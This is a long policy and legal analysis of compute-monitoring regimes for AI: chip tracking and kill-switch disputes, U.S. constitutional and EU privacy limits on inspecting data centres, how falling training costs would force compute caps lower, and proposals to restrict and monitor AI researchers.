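On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in chips but published no evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. Nvidia denied having any and argued that kill switches would help hackers. It also had a commercial reason to object, since it risked losing foreign customers. Transformer noted that neither the Chip Security Act nor location checks based on signal delay require a backdoor or a kill switch.

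The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that also supports it, told lawmakers that the bill ensures the required mechanisms do not affect how chips function. The June text published by the House Rules Committee is weaker. It says that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders a chip. This doesn't clearly forbid the department from requiring one, and the same passage leaves the department's other powers over exports intact.

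Critics have some reason to scrutinize the bill's wording. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version that would have required the department to assess whether chips also needed features to check their workloads, reduce their performance or shut them off. Under the June text, the department would instead have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considers stronger mechanisms, though the final wording could still differ.

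Supporters have a stronger case about what a location check reveals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a signal could locate a chip to within about 50 miles without giving anyone access to its data or control over its work. For a data centre whose address is already public, that is a very small loss of privacy. The Clipper chip, by contrast, was designed to let the government read private communications. The group also says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, but the June text would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where every exported chip is and who uses it.

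Nvidia has moved closer to the supporters. In 2025 it distinguished hardware backdoors from software features that the user controls, but in November 2026 it made its tracking software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies.

MIRI's draft goes well beyond tracking location. Article VII allows chips that report on their own work and that the Executive Council can switch off. These features would not strictly be backdoors, because customers would know about them, but they would give outsiders the kind of control that both Nvidia and China have objected to.

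### Small firms and universities

Monitoring costs much less per chip at a large site. Keeping an American and a Chinese inspector on duty day and night takes about ten people. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be $1.5 million a year, or $15 per chip in a cluster of 100,000. For a laboratory with 24 H100s, it would be $62,500 per chip each year, twice what each chip cost in 2025. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council would pay for the technical body, so the laboratory might not have to pay for the monitoring, but the expense explains why the laboratory would have to move its chips to a larger site.

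Many small developers already depend on the companies that own the larger sites. According to *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), start-ups that want to build models must make deals with the big cloud companies for computing capacity. Google has claimed that 70% of generative AI start-ups use its cloud, though Vipra and Myers West advise caution about the figure. A start-up that had avoided this dependence by buying its own servers might have to house them with a competitor.

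European privacy law offers some evidence that a rule can concentrate a market when large companies find it easier to follow. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Within a week, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely.

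A compute cap would restrict universities less than the chip rules would. Vipra and Myers West report that the largest academic model of recent years used only 1% of the computation of the largest industrial one. Most academic work could probably continue below 10^22 FLOP without approval, but big developers would lose much more.

But the ban would also give those developers some protection from competition. A company that had trained a model with 5×10^26 FLOP before the ban could keep selling it, while a new competitor would be limited to one five-hundredth of that. A temporary lead would become nearly permanent. Open models would preserve some competition, since anyone with enough chips can run one and offer it to customers. Governments could also regulate the prices of the older models or make their owners license them to others, but the draft includes neither measure.

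### Would unmonitored AI be worse?

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training runs and track researchers, but they argue that the alternative is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. AI could also help governments spy on their citizens, spread propaganda and run a police state. A halt would give societies time to set up checks on that power.

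The strength of this argument depends on whether anyone could control a superintelligence. MIRI doubts it, and if MIRI is right, the people who built one would lose power along with everyone else. The argument should therefore appeal most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI but don't trust those who would control it.

This argument is less convincing for AI that already exists. The draft would let a security ministry keep using current models to read messages or recognize faces, as long as it didn't train much better ones. Inspectors would look for forbidden training and have no mandate to protect the ministry's victims. The ministry's government would also have a complete list of who owned large clusters, most of which would be in a few places where it could easily take control of them.

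Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency. Requiring both American and Chinese consent would help protect each government from the other. But it would do little for a Chinese dissident or an American company that had angered the president, because neither government is likely to risk the agreement over how the other treats its own citizens.

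Supporters can also point out that large-scale training needs big data centres, and that the world has at most about 1,300 above 10 megawatts. Power meters and cameras at those sites would mainly affect the people who work there. This is a good response to the charge of mass surveillance if governments monitor only the largest sites and don't inspect the content of the work. But MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover thousands of smaller sites, and re-running chatbot work at even one large data centre could involve the private messages of millions of people.

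## What limits do privacy and free-speech rights set?

Congress could order most of the monitoring that MIRI wants, but it can't override the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police searching for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning a fair chance that the evidence is there. The First Amendment protects free speech, including the right not to say what the government wants said.

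Courts have had few chances to apply either right to AI chips. Lu, then a law student at Stanford, argued in a 2025 article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that the government could make compute providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google report objective figures, such as how much computation a customer used and for how long. She concluded that it would have a much weaker case for demanding the contents of the customer's work, or the provider's opinion of what a model might do.

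### When a cloud company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If a Microsoft employee looks through a customer's files for the company's own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, she can pass it to the police. But a company that searches mainly to help the government becomes the government's agent, and its search must meet the same standard as a police search.

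Appeals courts disagree about how to decide whether a company searched as a government agent. Some look at whether the government knew about the search and what the company intended, while others ask whether the government compelled it. Many of the recent cases involve images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report these images if they find them, but not to look for them. Courts have therefore ruled that Google and Facebook weren't government agents when they chose to scan users' files. Facebook only had to state a business purpose of its own.

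By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have made compute providers government agents, because it would have required them to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that required them to examine customers' training data probably would make them agents. Nothing public suggests that the big providers examine this data now, so they would struggle to show that they had started doing so for business reasons.

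If a provider's software flags a training run as suspicious and no employee checks it, officials may need a warrant to examine it. Two appeals courts have held that officials who open a file flagged only by software learn more than the company knew, so the company's own search doesn't excuse them from getting a warrant. Two others have disagreed. A provider with millions of customers would have to leave most of the checking to software, so this question could easily arise.

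### Why encryption matters

Even if the provider is a government agent, the customer has to show that she expected privacy and that society accepts that expectation as reasonable. Encrypting her data is good evidence that she expected privacy. The three big providers all offer encryption and confidential computing, which can hide her data even from the provider. Lu compares hiding data this way to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a sign that the contents are private.

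Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is like writing in code or a foreign language. The Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from working out what a message means once they lawfully have it. His critics reply that encryption also keeps people out, because nobody can read the message without the key. Lu thinks later Supreme Court rulings favour the critics, since the Court has grown more protective of digital records. Even if Kerr is right, officials would still need a lawful way to get the encrypted data from the provider.

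The government's best answer to a Fourth Amendment objection is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu accepts that the doctrine covers ordinary business records, such as how many chips a customer rented, when, and the method of payment, but does not think it covers the data that the chips processed. Similarly, a telephone company needs to know what number a caller dials, but the conversation stays private.

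The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided after Lu's article was published, strengthens her argument. Police investigating a Virginia bank robbery had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the bank. The Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though Google held the records and the police took only about two hours' worth. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Training data on a rented server is fairly similar.

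But the Court's reasoning depended partly on how hard it is to live without a phone, and few people need to rent a thousand AI chips. In *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects courts to give more protection to material that customers treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. A hospital's patient records would then get more protection than a public collection of web pages.

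A provider might try to remove the customer's privacy protection through its terms of service. In 2020 a federal trial court ruled that a Microsoft customer had agreed to let the company scan his OneDrive folders. But in 2010 an appeals court had ruled that emails stayed private even though the provider's terms let it look at them. Lu found no mention of monitoring for the police in the big providers' terms. If a new law made every provider add a clause about such monitoring, customers couldn't avoid it by switching providers, and a judge might doubt that they had consented.

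### Forced reports and forced code

The First Amendment would also allow a rule requiring simple usage reports. The government can generally make a business disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and disclosing them isn't too burdensome. Providers already record how many hours a customer uses each chip, so reporting those hours would take little extra work.

Deciding whether a model might help with cyberattacks is different, because the provider would have to give an opinion on a question experts dispute, and courts would probably demand a much stronger justification from the government. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to take positions on contested subjects. That ruling supports Lu on this point and gives regulators a legal reason to use a FLOP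 threshold, even if the threshold is a poor measure of danger.

Lu's most ambitious claim is that if only customers hold the encryption keys, a law requiring providers to inspect the data would in effect require them to write software that gives them access. The FBI tried something similar in 2016, when it got a court order requiring Apple to write software to bypass the security on a mass shooter's iPhone. Apple argued that this was compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way before any court settled the question.

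Courts have recognised since the 1990s that computer code can be speech. Lu argues that a provider's encryption expresses its views on privacy, and that forcing the provider to build a backdoor would make it contradict its promises to customers. The government would then have to show that the backdoor was narrowly tailored to a compelling need. Lu says it would probably fail, because the backdoor would expose all customers in order to find a few dangerous training runs, and the people behind those runs could add their own encryption.

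Lu's compelled-speech claim is the least convincing part of her argument. The main rulings she cites protected academics who wanted to publish encryption code so that others could learn from it. A decryption tool is more like a machine part. On Lu's theory, a rule requiring safety software in cars might also be compelled speech. A 1994 law still requires telephone companies to build wiretapping systems, but it generally doesn't make them decrypt messages when they lack the key. A decryption rule for cloud companies would therefore go further than Congress has gone before.

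Free speech could be a bigger obstacle to MIRI's limits on research. A paper about a more efficient training method is plainly speech, and American courts very rarely let the government block publication in advance. In 1979 a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A compute cap would be easier to defend because it limits how much computation a developer may use, regardless of what the model outputs.

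### Testing the line against the Supreme Court's cases

Most of the leading cases were about banks, telephones, hotels and junkyards. They fit Lu's distinction quite well:

| Case | What the Court decided | Sales register | Usage reports | Reading training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *California Bankers v. Shultz* (1974) | The government may make banks report large cash transactions | Supports it | Supports them | Little help |
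| *United States v. Miller* (1976) | Customers can't use the Fourth Amendment to protect their bank's records | Supports it | Supports them | Weak support, if the customer didn't encrypt the data |
| *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) | Police need no warrant to record the numbers a caller dials | Supports it | Supports them | Against, since it distinguishes numbers from conversations |
| *New York v. Burger* (1987) | Police may inspect junkyards without a warrant | Supports spot checks if chip dealing is closely regulated | Supports spot checks of providers on the same condition | Possible support for licensed developers |
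| *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) | Hotels may seek a neutral review before showing police their guest lists | Allows it, but dealers may contest demands to see records | Allows them, with the same right for providers | Against access on demand |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Police generally need a warrant for a week of phone location records | Little effect | Against reports that reveal a person's movements or habits | Against |
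| *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) | Getting even two hours of phone location records is a search | Probably allows it | Probably allows basic figures | Against |

*Shultz* is the closest precedent for a chip register. The banks objected to the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, but the Court said they were parties to the transactions they had to report. A chip dealer would also be a party to the sales it reported. The Court didn't decide whether customers could object to reports of large domestic transactions, because those in the case hadn't shown that they made any. Two justices in the majority also warned that much wider reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions. A register of sales to data centres would therefore be legally safer than one that included everyone who buys a gaming computer.

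A register of AI chip sales would probably be upheld even if courts began to protect people's purchase records. Unlike a person's long purchase history, a record that a company bought 500 AI chips reveals almost nothing about anyone's illnesses, religion or politics. Opponents of a register could still find some support in Justice Samuel Alito's dissent in *Chatrie*. According to WilmerHale, he warned that the majority's reasoning could eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases, though he thinks the third-party doctrine still covers them.

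*Chatrie* could be a bigger obstacle to a monitoring system that starts with anonymous data. In that case, Google first gave the police unnamed records for 19 people, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three. Monitors could similarly collect anonymous usage figures and then ask for the names behind the suspicious ones. The Court's majority didn't decide whether the warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor thought it wasn't, because the police chose whom to investigate further without going back to a judge. A compute law could avoid that objection by specifying in advance which figures trigger a demand for a name.

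*Burger* and *Patel* matter most for inspections. In *Burger*, the police asked a Brooklyn junkyard owner for his licence and his list of cars, and he had neither. The Court let them search without a warrant because the state regulated junkyards closely to prevent car theft, surprise visits were necessary, and the law limited when and what the police could inspect. In *Patel*, the Court refused to extend this rule to hotels. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries (alcohol, guns, mining and junkyards) and that hotels posed no clear and significant risk to the public.

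AI companies are not on the list of closely regulated industries, and Congress couldn't add them just by giving them that label. Congress would have a better argument than Los Angeles had for hotels if it could show that large training runs are dangerous and first set up a detailed licensing system. Even under *Patel*, inspectors would only have to let an owner who objected put the case to a neutral official first. In the meantime, they could guard the records or chips to keep anyone from removing them.

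Lu's line is hardest to draw for the sensors that detect training. These can reveal what kind of work a customer is doing without reading any files. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that a city was searching people's homes when its meters recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the pattern showed what residents were doing. The court allowed the meters, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes, but warned that more frequent readings might change the result. Sensors that detect training take readings far more often. Privacy protection is weaker for a data centre than for a home, but judges may not treat the sensors' readings as ordinary usage figures.

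### Warrants for treaty inspectors

Officials can look for data centres from above without a warrant. In 1986 the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a Dow chemical plant from an aeroplane. But in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), it ruled that police needed a warrant to measure a home's heat from outside, which they had done to find lamps for growing marijuana. Officials would presumably also need a warrant to find AI chips in a house this way.

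The United States already has rules for letting international inspectors inside private chemical plants. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must first ask the owner's permission, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection, that the inspectors chose it by the treaty's procedures, and what they want to see. It doesn't have to suspect the owner of anything. If the paperwork is in order, the judge must promptly issue the warrant, and anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspection breaks the law.

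This would suit occasional visits to declared data centres, since a judge could easily check whether a site was on the register, but it would suit permanent monitoring less well. For many kinds of chemical plant, a judge can authorise no more than two routine inspections a year, and the warrant must give a closing date. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors might be on site every day for decades. However, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections* allows an agreement about a particular chemical facility to replace the usual procedures. Congress could make a similar agreement a licence condition for every covered cluster.

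Inspecting the data in a cluster would be a bigger problem. Inspectors at chemical plants generally can't look at research, personnel, pricing or patent data unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it, and they can't send samples to laboratories outside the United States. A training run consists largely of research data. If Congress applied the same exclusion to AI, inspectors could count the chips but couldn't check whether the training methods were on the approved list. If it also applied the rule on samples, inspectors would have to re-run American work in the United States, which would be slower to set up but safer for trade secrets.

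A cloud company also can't consent on behalf of its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that a hotel clerk couldn't let police into a guest's room, and a provider that opened its customers' data to inspectors would be in a very similar position. The chemical rules don't cover this because a chemical plant rarely stores thousands of other people's private papers.

The government needs a criminal search warrant to carry out a challenge inspection without the owner's consent, and getting one requires evidence that somebody has broken or is breaking the law. MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If China's evidence of a secret cluster in Nevada were a tip from a spy it wouldn't name, an American judge might well refuse the warrant, which would put the United States in violation of the treaty. Congress could make it illegal to run an undeclared cluster and let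 judges consider satellite images and missing sales records, but it couldn't remove the need for probable cause.

### The European position

European law protects some records that American law does not. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for private life and communications in Article 7 and the protection of personal data in Article 8. People keep these protections when they give their data to a company. A law may limit these rights only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim.

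In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of calls and messages for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a good reason to keep some records. It objected that the law covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to any crime, didn't require a court or independent body to approve access, and didn't require companies to keep the data within the EU.

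A register of large clusters would probably be upheld, because it would hold little personal data and cover only owners of equipment the law regards as dangerous. Blanket records of every cloud customer's activity would be much harder to defend, even if they left out the contents. The Court has since allowed some exceptions. In 2020 it ruled that governments could order general retention of communications data during a serious threat to national security, but only for a limited time and under independent review. It also allowed governments to require companies to keep basic records of customers' identities, so cloud identity checks might be lawful in Europe. But MIRI's agreement has no end date, so a government that relied on the national-security exception would have to keep proving that the threat was real.

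European courts would also object to where the data went, because MIRI's draft would have the technical body pass everything it learned to the United States and China. In 2017 the Court of Justice said the EU couldn't conclude a planned agreement to share airline passenger data with Canada, because parts of it violated the Charter. In 2020 it struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to American companies, mainly because of American surveillance. Irish regulators fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data, though TikTok appealed. The EU could probably join MIRI's agreement only if the technical body filtered out Europeans' personal data or European inspectors did the checking themselves.

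### How far companies can rely on these rights

American companies have Fourth Amendment rights, and inspectors generally need a warrant or an accepted exception to enter their private premises. But the Supreme Court said in 1950 that companies can't claim as much privacy as individuals. Companies also can't withhold records because the records would incriminate them. Their free-speech rights are stronger, which may explain why a provider would prefer to argue that it is being compelled to speak when its customers' privacy is at stake.

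In Europe, a company can rely on Article 8 only if its official name identifies a person, as in a family partnership. Companies have some protection against searches of their offices, but the courts let governments intrude further there than in a home. A company can also argue that an inspection interferes with its property or its freedom to do business. A laboratory worried about its trade secrets would rely mostly on these commercial rights, which governments can restrict more easily than the right to privacy.

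### Three cases

Suppose a consultant in Ohio buys a server with eight H100s for about $250,000. The government could require the dealer to report the sale, and she would probably lose if she sued to block the requirement. The server is half the size at which MIRI's rules begin, so owning it would not be evidence of a violation. If she kept it at home, police would need a warrant to enter. They might have enough evidence for one if two other dealers had each sold her eight more H100s and her house was using far more electricity than before. In Germany, her name on a register of chip sales would be personal data, so the law would have to specify why officials needed it, who could see it and how long they could keep it.

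A start-up that rents 64 H100s for ten days to train a model on hospital scans could use about 5.5×10^22 FLOP, well above MIRI's reporting limit of 10^22. Its provider could tell the government who the customer was, how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors would find it much harder to see the scans, especially if the start-up held the encryption keys.

MIRI's draft lets the technical body exempt specialised medical systems, but someone would first have to check that the system was medical, which they couldn't do from the usage figures. An American inspector might look at a small sample of scans with the patients' names removed. If the start-up were in France, letting a Chinese inspector see the scans would probably break data protection law, which gives health data extra protection. In the United States, the patients might have little say, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal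 and the hospital already holds their records. They would largely depend on the hospital or the start-up to object.

A frontier laboratory with 100,000 chips would have the weakest case against inspection of its work. Congress could license it, put inspectors in its building and require it to report every large training run. The laboratory could still ask a court to keep inspectors away from code they didn't need to see, and it could challenge a rule requiring it to certify a model as dangerous when its scientists disagreed.

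Its customers' conversations would be much harder to inspect. Random selection is a fair way to choose which plants to visit, but it doesn't give a judge probable cause to let the government read someone's messages. The government would have to persuade the courts that the inspection was a safety check and not a criminal search, as it has for roadside tests of drivers. It would have a better chance if software re-ran the conversations without showing them to anyone and the law barred police from using the results. Even then, the inspection could be more intrusive than a roadside test that takes a few minutes, because someone who has asked a chatbot about an illness could lose control of a very private record.

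## Would the monitoring have to expand to keep working?

MIRI based its limits on what developers could do with 2025 methods. As those methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less computation, so a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models every year.

According to *The Closing Window*, governments would have to lower the cap because a developer in a declared facility could eventually train a dangerous model without exceeding it. They would also have to monitor smaller clusters, since someone could eventually train such a model on a cluster too small for the rules to cover.

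### How fast training is getting cheaper

The draft relies on an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The computation needed therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3), which Scher and colleagues round to 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6.

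That estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. It measures how much ability rises with computation among models trained in the same way, then attributes the remaining improvement over time to better methods and data. Its central estimate is a factor of 6 a year. But only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for the first step, and the estimate ranges from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on the family.

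In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up once somebody has reached a given level. Catching up is easier than leading, because latecomers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs. For each score on a set of tests, Scher tracked the least computation anyone had needed to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median score, or almost 60 on a weighted average.

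The results for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, so a critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact figure. His overall guess was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the computation needed to match one DeepSeek model. The critic forecast a 13-fold fall, though he thought test scores exaggerated real progress.

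Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It acknowledges that this guess might change from one day to the next. A factor of 3 is therefore near the bottom of the recent estimates, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

### How long the limits would last

If the computation needed falls by a constant factor every year, the time it takes to fall by any given amount is:

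years = log(total reduction) ÷ log(yearly factor)

A fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP is a 100-fold reduction, which takes 4.2 years at a factor of 3 per year. The table gives the same calculation for other reductions and rates. It counts a gaming computer as between a tenth and a third of an H100.

| Change | 3 a year | 6 a year | 16 a year | 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today takes 10^22 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
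| Work that needs 16 H100s today needs one | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| Work that needs 16 H100s today needs one gaming computer | 3.5–4.6 years | 2.2–2.8 years | 1.4–1.8 years | 0.9–1.2 years |
| A model like Grok 4 (5×10^26 FLOP) takes 10^24 | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |

The top row means that in about four years, even at the slowest of these rates, someone with sixteen H100s could train a model equivalent to one at today's legal limit in a week, without telling anyone. That model might not be dangerous, since MIRI chose the limit to leave some margin. The draft would also let people keep running Grok 4, which already exists. The regime would fail when a model more dangerous than any existing one needed so little compute that someone could train it unnoticed. If such a model took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, it would fit under the cap after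 8.4 years at a factor of 3 a year, or 5.1 years at a factor of 6.

The two right-hand columns probably make the danger look closer than it is, because they use the rates at which developers catch up to leading models, and during a halt nobody could legally train a new leading model for others to imitate. People could still imitate the models that existed when the halt began, which is another reason MIRI wants the halt to start before anyone builds a dangerous model.

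### Whom the monitoring would reach

Governments could lower the computation limits to compensate for better algorithms. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an international agency that could do this, and MIRI's technical body would have a similar power.

Lower limits would affect more people. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the reporting threshold would have to drop from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP after 4.2 years to catch models of the same ability. One H100 can do 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours, so a doctoral student who wanted to run a single rented chip over a weekend would have to tell the authorities first.

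The limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall. A limit of one H100-equivalent would extend monitoring to small firms and consultants with a single server, and a tenth of that would extend it to many people with gaming computers. Governments could hardly move all those machines into declared facilities, so they would have to monitor them in people's homes or restrict what the chips could do.

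Cheaper hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a yearly factor of 3 from better methods, the cost of reaching a given ability would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. A result that took $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025 would take about $2,200 of hardware four years later.

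Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if algorithmic progress continued at a factor of 3, any monitoring short of "draconian" would work for only a few years, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

### Other pressures on the limits

Developers are also getting better at training models across distant sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on chips spread over three continents, using about 6×10^22 FLOP. In May 2025 it released a 32-billion-parameter model refined in a similar way. The 2024 run used about a seventeenth of the computation MIRI would allow, so it doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way, but it was well above the draft's reporting threshold.

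The draft's memory limit is one defence against this. If it weren't enough, *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet companies to look for data-transfer patterns that might indicate distributed training. The second measure would have internet companies watching traffic from customers who have nothing to do with AI. In Europe, a law requiring them to keep records of everyone's traffic for this purpose could face the same objections as the data-retention law that the EU's highest court struck down in 2014.

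Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can also replace some training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold saving in training computation on some science and mathematics tests. Higher running costs offset part of that saving. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, but cost more to run because its answers used many more tokens. If dangerous abilities required very long computation, only large clusters could supply it. Inspectors would already be at those clusters, but they would also have to screen what people asked the models to do.

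If gaming computers improved, more privately owned machines would be able to carry out a dangerous training run. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might have to restrict research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The agreement would then cover the design of products sold in ordinary shops as well as data-centre chips.

AI systems that do AI research could speed up all of these trends. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of advancing the field much. By June 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few or no human experts. Inspectors would learn much less from interviewing scientists, and would depend more on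 finding small clusters, which is already the hardest part of the search.

### The draft's answer is to ban some research

Article VIII would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict training methods that work outside monitored facilities, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and improvements to AI chips and chip manufacturing. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member countries would have to stop anyone from doing banned research, and could not fund it, teach it, publish it or provide chips for it.

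Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. It would often be hard to tell whether it did. A doctoral student who found a way to train a tumour-detection model with half the computation might not know whether the method would do the same for a chatbot until she tested it, and the test could be illegal.

Inspectors can't enforce such a ban by watching only large clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. But the early work would fit well below the draft's 16-chip limit, so inspectors would mainly have to monitor the researchers themselves.

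### Monitoring the researchers

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that stays in contact with scientists working near the restricted research areas and punishes violations. The technical body could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones. A scientist's own government could supervise the interviews to prevent misconduct. The technical body could also track where these people live and work, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing banned research.

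The number of people affected depends on how broadly governments define the relevant expertise. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ about a million, and several million to tens of millions know the basics of AI. Tracking a few thousand people would be feasible. However, someone outside that group might develop an approach to AI that needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and finding that person would mean monitoring far more people.

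*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures, including reviewing papers before publication and putting monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Some researchers might have to work in secured rooms without their phones. The paper also mentions lie detectors, which the CIA and the National Security Agency use on their staff, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, screening 50,000 researchers would flag about 5,000 innocent ones. The paper doesn't endorse every measure, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

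Tracking a scientist's movements and jobs would reveal far more about her than a chip register does about a server's owner, even if she had never broken a rule. She also couldn't avoid the monitoring by selling her chips, because it would depend on what she knows.

### What the precedents support

Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. It paid them for civilian research and helped them stay in touch with colleagues abroad. This suggests that governments can keep track of dangerous expertise partly by helping the people who have it. But the centre offered work to scientists whose jobs were already disappearing, while an AI agreement would abolish well-paid jobs.

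The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer precedent for secrecy because it made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. It allowed the death penalty for sharing that information with treasonous intent. Scher and colleagues mention the act as a possible template if governments want severe penalties, and suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the American government stop inventors from publishing or even using an invention, and agencies have applied it to hundreds of patents on cryptography.

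However, nuclear secrecy began inside a government project, and a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can track. AI research developed in universities and companies that published much of their work. Cryptography is closer to AI in this respect. The United States treated encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996, but by then much of the knowledge was public and programmers abroad could use it.

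Opponents can also appeal to academic freedom. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be free of constraint. China has ratified a United Nations covenant that requires governments to respect the freedom scientific research needs, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. Governments already limit this freedom for safety, for example by regulating experiments on dangerous viruses. But those rules mostly concern particular materials and procedures, while Article VIII would also forbid research that produces only ideas.

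A scientist might avoid permitted topics too, if a mistake could end her career. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to catch economic spies, but prosecutors also charged academics over paperwork about their Chinese connections, and several cases collapsed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, a year after his arrest. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 American scientists of Chinese descent, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Article IX would let officials from both the United States and China question scientists like these.

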